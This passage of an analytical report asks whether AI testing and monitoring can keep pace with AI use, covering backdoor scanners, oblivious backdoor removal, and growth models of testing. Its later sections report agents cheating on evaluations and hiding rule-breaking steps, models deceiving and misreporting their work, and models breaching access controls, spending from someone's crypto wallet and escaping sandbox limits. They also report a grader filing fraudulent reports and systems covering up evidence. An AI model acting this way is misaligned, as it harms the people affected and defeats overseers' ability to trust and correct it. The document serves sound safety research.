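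Microsoft has tried to recover triggers without any examples or advance knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It announced a scanner for models with public weights in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026), and its researchers described the method in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. Because language models tend to memorise training data, the scanner can get a model to reproduce some of the examples that planted the backdoor. It then looks for fragments that recur and ranks them by how they affect the model's output and its attention (the weight it gives to each earlier token).

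*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones, though 13 clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to 21%. The planted output varies more in models trained to write insecure code, and there the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six cases. The method has no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

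*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a trigger of that kind. The model had a backdoor that responded to obsessive interest in a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. When the model generated 512 texts with no prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. That text was an ordinary question about a Harry Potter book, which would not have activated the backdoor. Another scoring method ranked it second of the 512, between two meaningless strings of numbers, so an auditor might have noticed the subject but would still have had to guess the obsessive tone.

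Memorised examples are also unlikely to reveal a fault that nobody planted, which limits both the scanner and text completion in AuditBench. For instance, the model trained on poisonous fish recipes may have memorised nothing about fishing trips.

### Repairing a fault without finding it

Someone who washes their hands removes germs without first detecting them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use this comparison to introduce methods that provably remove backdoors, including undetectable ones. They start from an old idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds whole numbers on a clock face with $n$ positions, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and relies on the identity

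$$x + y = (x + u) + (y - u)$$

The user asks the program for $x + u$, for $y - u$, and then for the sum of the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this with new random values of $u$ and takes the most common result, the errors almost disappear. The chance that fewer than half of the repetitions come out right is about 1% with 101 repetitions and less than one in a trillion with 1,001. This works even though the user never learns which inputs the program gets wrong. A backdoor for one particular sum would be useless to an attacker, because the user almost never asks for that sum directly.

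The method works because the answer to one sum can be worked out from the answers to other, random sums. Goldwasser and colleagues extend it to tasks where the correct answers are close to a linear function of the input (a weighted sum) or to a polynomial. For these tasks, they can compute a safe answer for any single input. They can produce an entire clean model for some yes-or-no tasks, such as those where the answer depends on only a few bits of the input or follows a shallow decision tree. The methods make assumptions only about the task, not about the model, which may come from an attacker. They only query the model, so nobody has to interpret its weights.

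Language models are very different from these cases. The right reply to a request for medical advice isn't a weighted sum of the tokens in the request, and nobody knows how to break such a request into random requests whose answers could be combined into a safe reply. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can remove backdoors securely without some assumption about the task. They call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real systems.

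Rewording a request several times and comparing the answers may fail to expose a model that misbehaves whenever a certain subject comes up, because every version is about that subject and may get the same bad answer. This approach resembles randomized smoothing, a defence that queries a model at many points close to the original input. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that an attacker can defeat smoothing by corrupting the model's answers throughout that neighbourhood. Their own methods avoid this by querying random inputs from the whole distribution, each of which is unlikely to be corrupted.

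## Whether inspection grows as fast as what must be inspected

The third premise is that inspectors' effort grows more slowly than the number of routes to harm. It covers failures that inspectors could find with enough effort, and leaves out the kinds of hidden behaviour that no feasible search would reveal. A random sample with no failures puts an upper bound on a model's failure rate, however many routes there are. For sampling, the premise therefore becomes a claim that testing grows more slowly than use of the model.

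### Ten times the use and three times the tests

Suppose people use a model $N$ times a year, and its developer runs $n$ tests on the same mix of situations, all of them clean. By the $3/n$ bound, the number of failures a year that the tests leave possible is

$$F = \frac{3N}{n}$$

If use grows by a factor of $g$ each year and testing by a factor of $h$, then after $t$ years

$$F_t = F_0 \left(\frac{g}{h}\right)^t$$

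If use grows tenfold a year and testing grows threefold, $F$, the number of daily failures that testing can't rule out, grows 3.3-fold a year. A developer that starts with a billion queries a day and a million clean tests can't rule out 3,000 failures a day. After one year it can't rule out 10,000, and after three years about 111,000, even if every test has come out clean.

Over the same three years, the upper limit on the failure rate falls from three in a million queries to about one in nine million. In this example, the argument's conclusion that assurance shrinks holds for a regulator who counts failures across the whole population, but not for individual users, whose assurance improves every year.

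A one-off improvement that makes testing $G$ times as efficient delays the problem by

$$t = \frac{\ln G}{\ln (g/h)}$$

years. The 800-fold gain that Yang and colleagues measured on GPT-2 Small would buy about five and a half years, if it carried over to real harms in large models. A further 3.3-fold gain every year would hold $F$ steady for good, so a lot depends on whether better methods arrive continually or only now and then.

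A developer can also tie testing to use. If it checks a share $s$ of all traffic, then $n = sN$ and $F = 3/s$. A check of 1% that finds no failures leaves room for 300, whether the model answered a million queries or a trillion. The cost rises with use, but revenue probably does too. This answers the third premise well for failures that society can tolerate by the hundred. For a failure that must not happen even once, $s$ would have to exceed 3, so the developer would have to test the model more than three times as much as people use it. Checking real traffic also finds failures only after they have happened, unless a monitor can block them in time.

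Longer tasks take more steps to test. If a typical run has $T$ steps and the developer can test $B$ steps in all, it can run only $B/T$ tests, so $F = 3NT/B$. To keep $F$ from rising, $B$ must grow as fast as $NT$, the total number of steps that models take in use.

### A constant distance behind

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model a different delay, the time testers take to notice that a model has become able to do something dangerous. They place dangerous capabilities on one scale from 0 to 10 and assume that each level needs its own tests. The model's true level is $y_t$, and the testers' estimate $\hat{y}$ is the highest level at which a test has succeeded. Tests above the true level always fail, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. If $r(u)$ is the rate at which tests detect capabilities near level $u$, then

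$$P(\hat{y} \le y) = \exp\left(-\int_{y}^{y_t} r(u)\, du\right)$$

When $r$ is a constant $k$, the chance that the estimate is more than $x$ levels too low is $e^{-kx}$, and the average shortfall settles at $1/k$. Testers are then always behind, but they don't fall further behind as models improve, as long as they keep building equally good tests for each new level.

In the team's examples, a model gains one level per time step, and testers want to know when it passes level 5. The published results match detection rates of 2 for a strong set of tests and 0.5 for a weak one. The last two rows show what happens if the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody has built new tests.

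| Tests | Chance of never noticing | Average delay if noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong throughout | close to 0 | 0.5 steps |
| Weak throughout | just under 0.1 | 1.5 steps |
| Strong, then thin above level 6 | about 0.1 | just under 0.5 steps |
| Weak, then thin above level 6 | 0.4 | 1.27 steps |

The strong tests still do well in the third row because they cover one full level beyond the threshold. If the threshold itself lies where the tests are thin, both teams miss the crossing more than 80% of the time, and good tests at lower levels don't help. (The shorter delay in the last row is no improvement, since it leaves out the 40% of cases in which nobody notices.)

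These numbers are illustrative, and real dangers don't lie on a single scale. Unlike the growth rates, though, the model accounts for which capability levels the tests cover. A developer could run a hundred times as many tests as last year and still fall behind if all of them concern what last year's models could do. Bova and colleagues expect tests to become sparser at higher capability levels because competition leaves less time to build them and because an AI model may have reasons to underperform. They also warn that people working to a deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false alarm.

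### How fast use is growing

Google publishes some of the clearest usage figures. In October 2025, its models processed 7 billion tokens a minute for developers who connect their own software to them, and its Gemini app had more than 650 million monthly users, according to Storyboard18's *Sundar Pichai hails Google-parent Alphabet's first $100 billion quarter* (2025). A year later, Google's chief executive, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026), reported nearly 32 billion tokens a minute and one billion users. Tokens per minute grew about 4.6-fold and users about 1.5-fold.

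TechRepublic's *AI Helps Alphabet Shatter $100B Revenue Record* (2025) reports that a broader token count, which includes Google's own products, grew more than 20-fold in the twelve months to October 2025. It stood at 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 30 billion a minute, so comparing it with the developers' figure for 2026 would show almost no growth. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that such counts mostly measure computing effort. One of Google's reasoning models used about 17 times as many tokens per request as the version before it. Growth had also slowed. The count rose from 980 trillion tokens a month in June 2025 to 1.3 quadrillion by October, an annual pace of about 2.3-fold.

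The objection has some force, because 17 times as much reasoning doesn't give a model 17 times as many chances to hurt someone. The growth model's result depends heavily on which series is used to measure growth in use. If testing grows threefold a year, an 800-fold gain in efficiency would let it keep up for about 16 years if use grows 4.6-fold a year, but for three and a half years if use grows 20-fold. Measured against the growth in app users, testing would gain ground without any new method.

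METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents and is independent of the companies that sell the models, estimates how long a task models can complete. Its measure, the 50% time horizon, is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or 6.9-fold growth a year. The older tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days for the same period, or 4.6-fold growth a year. Most of the tasks involve software, and METR (2026) warns that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires looking at a computer screen.

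The horizon measures what models can do, but people may delegate much less. Anthropic reports that the longest uninterrupted runs of its coding agent, Claude Code, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. At that pace they would grow about tenfold in a year, though three months is a short period to extrapolate from. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that it came only from better models. If Anthropic is right, use can outgrow testing between releases. Three months after a developer tests a model on 25-minute runs, customers may be leaving the same model to work for 45 minutes.

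All of these figures except METR's come from the companies themselves. There seems to be no public time series for the number of agents at work or the steps they take, which make up the quantity $NT$ that testing has to match.

### Where a set of tests runs out

The best-documented case of tests failing to keep up with models is METR's task set. To measure a model's time horizon, METR runs an agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, then fits a curve showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Since May 8, 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. When a model completes almost every task, there are too few failures to show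 where the curve would cross 50%.

This resembles the thin tests in Bova and colleagues' model, although a long time horizon is not in itself dangerous. Longer tasks are expensive to build because METR pays experts to carry out most of them and records how long they take. A task twice as long needs about twice as many expert hours, so if horizons grow 6.9-fold a year, the human time needed to calibrate each new task at the frontier grows about as fast. This is probably the clearest evidence for the third premise, but it applies only to tests that need a human benchmark. Developers can check whether an agent broke a rule without knowing how long a person would have taken.

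Better models have also made the results harder to score. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The model's horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted attempts to cheat as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, that difference equals about 20 months of progress. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's report before publication.

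The roughly 1,000 runs in such an evaluation could finish in about a day, but the whole process takes METR at least one to two weeks because software breaks and several people have to check the runs that look like cheating. METR doesn't promise to cover every model, and its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a measurement. More funding may help, since METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That figure covers only one evaluator, and there seems to be no public data on how fast testing as a whole is growing.

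Developers can automate more of the inspection. OpenAI uses AI judges to search millions of real conversations for misbehaviour that nobody had anticipated. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models, so a drop in mood is a simple way to choose which conversations to check. The judges can keep covering the same share of traffic as it grows, but they find faults only after users have encountered them.

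### Researchers that cost four dollars an hour

Automation could also speed up safety research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a project in which nine copies of Claude closed 97% of a performance gap in a total of 800 hours of work, for about $18,000. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week.

Anthropic's larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), is the work on automated repairs mentioned under auditing, now with a more cautious title. It covered ten kinds of failure that researchers can already measure, such as flattery, deception and leaking private information. For each kind, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and applied it to a small model for about 30 minutes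 on one processor. A separate program then scored the model on three to five tests of the failure and rejected methods that damaged its general ability. The agents shared their results and tried again.

For all ten failures, the best methods improved the score on a further test that the agents never saw. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In separate week-long runs, a dozen agents at a time reduced all ten failures together in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. This gives some hope that repairs can keep up with model size, though both models are small by current commercial standards.

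Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the team paid human researchers $150 an hour. The $4 covers only the use of the research model, not the processors that train the target. The earlier project's figure was $22.50 an hour, but the two projects did different work, so the difference isn't evidence of falling costs. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best idea from 28 experienced researchers. But the researchers had one attempt each, while the agents' best score was the highest of about 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

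They conclude that people should choose or build the tests and that agents can then search for methods. This doesn't address the hardest part of the third premise, because someone still has to discover a new kind of failure before agents can reduce it. The agents also need several tests, because when agents improved the score on only one, the repair didn't carry over to others.

Research done by AI agents may also contain errors that nobody notices. The team excluded about 38 of 1,601 runs (2.4%) because it had detected cheating. Some agents resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, built training data that imitated the test, or hid a step that broke the rules. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even honest agents could produce convincing work with systematic mistakes that neither people nor other agents spot. This is most likely on tasks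 that are hard to supervise, where no test can show whether an answer is right. Inspection could then grow quickly while people's confidence in it grew faster than was justified.

The premise depends most on whether auditors improve as fast as the models they audit. Nobody appears to have published results for successive generations of auditors on the same set of hidden behaviours. Researchers could use AuditBench to get such results, but its main experiments used only one small model as the auditor.

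### The record of 2026

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, because of what it found in internal tests. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse than the previous model in two safety evaluations. The tests caught these faults before release, but the faults can't have been very rare, since they lowered the model's scores in ordinary tests.

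OpenAI found out only in August that one of its agents had got into Medicare files in June, and Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached outside organisations during tests dating back to April. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the first cases that OpenAI published in September, along with a new internal process for reporting problems. By mid-October the list had 19 incidents, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI had found or disclosed them months later.

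In one of the June cases, a model got round the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Its written reasoning contained repeated doubts about whether this was ethical, but the automated grader that checked its work did not consistently treat the behaviour as a problem. In another case, on June 26, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and made a payment from it. OpenAI discovered this in September. The models' reasoning showed plain signs of trouble in both cases, so the delay had little to do with the number of possible routes. Either nobody was checking these runs for such behaviour, or the check failed.

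Later detection was faster. On September 20, a model in training got round its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI has since extended this kind of monitoring to all its reinforcement learning and evaluation runs. But someone must also respond to the alerts, and OpenAI concedes in its technical report on the July break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response," as quoted by Gizmodo.

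On an optimistic reading of this record, the delay shrank from months to minutes within one summer. But several serious incidents went unnoticed for a whole season, and more may follow. Forlini reports that in the most recent case, on October 6, the model at fault was itself an automated grader, which tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

### Why the known cases are a biased sample

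The number of incidents that the public hears about depends on three things:

$$\text{reported} = \text{occurred} \times \text{share detected} \times \text{share disclosed}$$

If a company goes from detecting 10% of incidents to 30%, its published count triples even if its models behave as before. OpenAI began looking much harder for incidents after the Hugging Face break-in, so a rise in its count isn't enough by itself to show that behaviour got worse.

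The delays are biased too. A review that starts in August can find a June incident only after a delay of at least a month, so the long delays partly reflect when the review began. Delays for recent incidents, such as those from September, will instead look too short, because by mid-October nobody could have found one after a four-month delay.

Successes before release are probably the least visible. A developer that finds and repairs a fault in testing usually has no incident to announce, whereas shelving a model makes the news. The public record therefore contains a few dramatic successes and failures, and no one can work out the overall ratio of successes to failures from it.

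An outside catalogue has similar gaps. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. Eighteen come from METR's own evaluations, chosen for their interest from more than 100 successful attempts at cheating. Another 24 come from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its models. Anthropic's large share may only mean that it publishes more detail than other companies. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch. The catalogue also records no agent that effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, but this is now out of date, because METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up signs of misbehaviour. If this becomes common, inspectors will detect a smaller share of incidents while models become more capable.

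### Measurements that would decide between the two sides

Researchers could start by planting the same behaviours in models of several sizes and giving auditors the same budget for each. The models would need the same training data, and each trigger would have to be equally rare in all of them. One group of auditors would stay the same for every model size, while a second would use an auditor as large as the model under test. If both groups succeeded less often on larger models, this would support the third premise. If only the fixed group did, inspection could keep up for as long as developers can trust their largest models to do it. If neither did, size alone would not be the problem. Distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 40% one takes nearly 400 runs per size, and more if runs on the same behaviour tend to succeed or fail together.

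Planted behaviours may be unlike natural ones, so a second experiment would use natural failures. Two teams with equal budgets would examine each new generation of a model separately, then compare lists of the failures they found. The share of the second team's list that the first team also found would estimate the first team's coverage, as in capture–recapture. A fall in coverage from 60% to 40% between generations would suggest that inspection was falling behind. A few planted faults would show whether the teams tend to miss the same things. If each team finds half of these faults independently, about a quarter should appear on both lists, and a much larger overlap would mean that the teams share blind spots.

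Access is no longer the main obstacle to red-teaming an AI company's internal monitoring. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026, and that people from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's later that year. Both exercises found new weaknesses.

Forecasts would test inspection against real use. Before each release, a developer would give an outside body its predicted rate for every known kind of misbehaviour and the probability that a serious new kind will appear within six months. Nobody could revise these after release, as OpenAI did with its deployment simulation for GPT-5.4. If forecast errors grew with each model generation or with the length of the tasks, that would support the argument that inspection is falling behind, while stable errors and few surprises would count against it. Even a short series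 could expose serious overconfidence. If a developer gives a 10% chance of a surprise for each of ten releases and those forecasts are right, the chance of four or more surprises is only about 1.3%.

The most direct measurement is the share of serious failures that people first discover in use. If a developer finds $D$ serious failures before release and $U$ more turn up during the following year, that share is

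$$\frac{U}{D + U}$$

If the share of failures found only after release rose over several generations of models, that would support the argument that inspection is falling behind, while a fall would count against it. Suppose a developer finds 40 failures before releasing one model and 10 afterwards, then 60 and 30 for the next, so the share rises from 20% to 33%. If monitoring after release has become twice as sensitive, the old monitoring would have found only about 15 of those 30, and the share would still be 20%. The developer therefore has to keep monitoring constant or measure its sensitivity, for example by staging known failures.

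The calculation also needs records that developers don't now have to publish, including failures they found and repaired before release. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, set out the choices involved in collecting such records, including who has to report, whether near misses count as well as actual harm, how to enforce the duty, and whether reporters can stay anonymous. A system that recorded only actual harm would leave out most of $D$, because failures found before release have usually harmed nobody.

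Training can also distort the count. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* advises evaluators to ask whether a developer's training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment. Training on the incidents that monitors catch would reduce $U$ even if it only made the next model harder to catch, so evaluators would again need an auditing method that isn't used in training.
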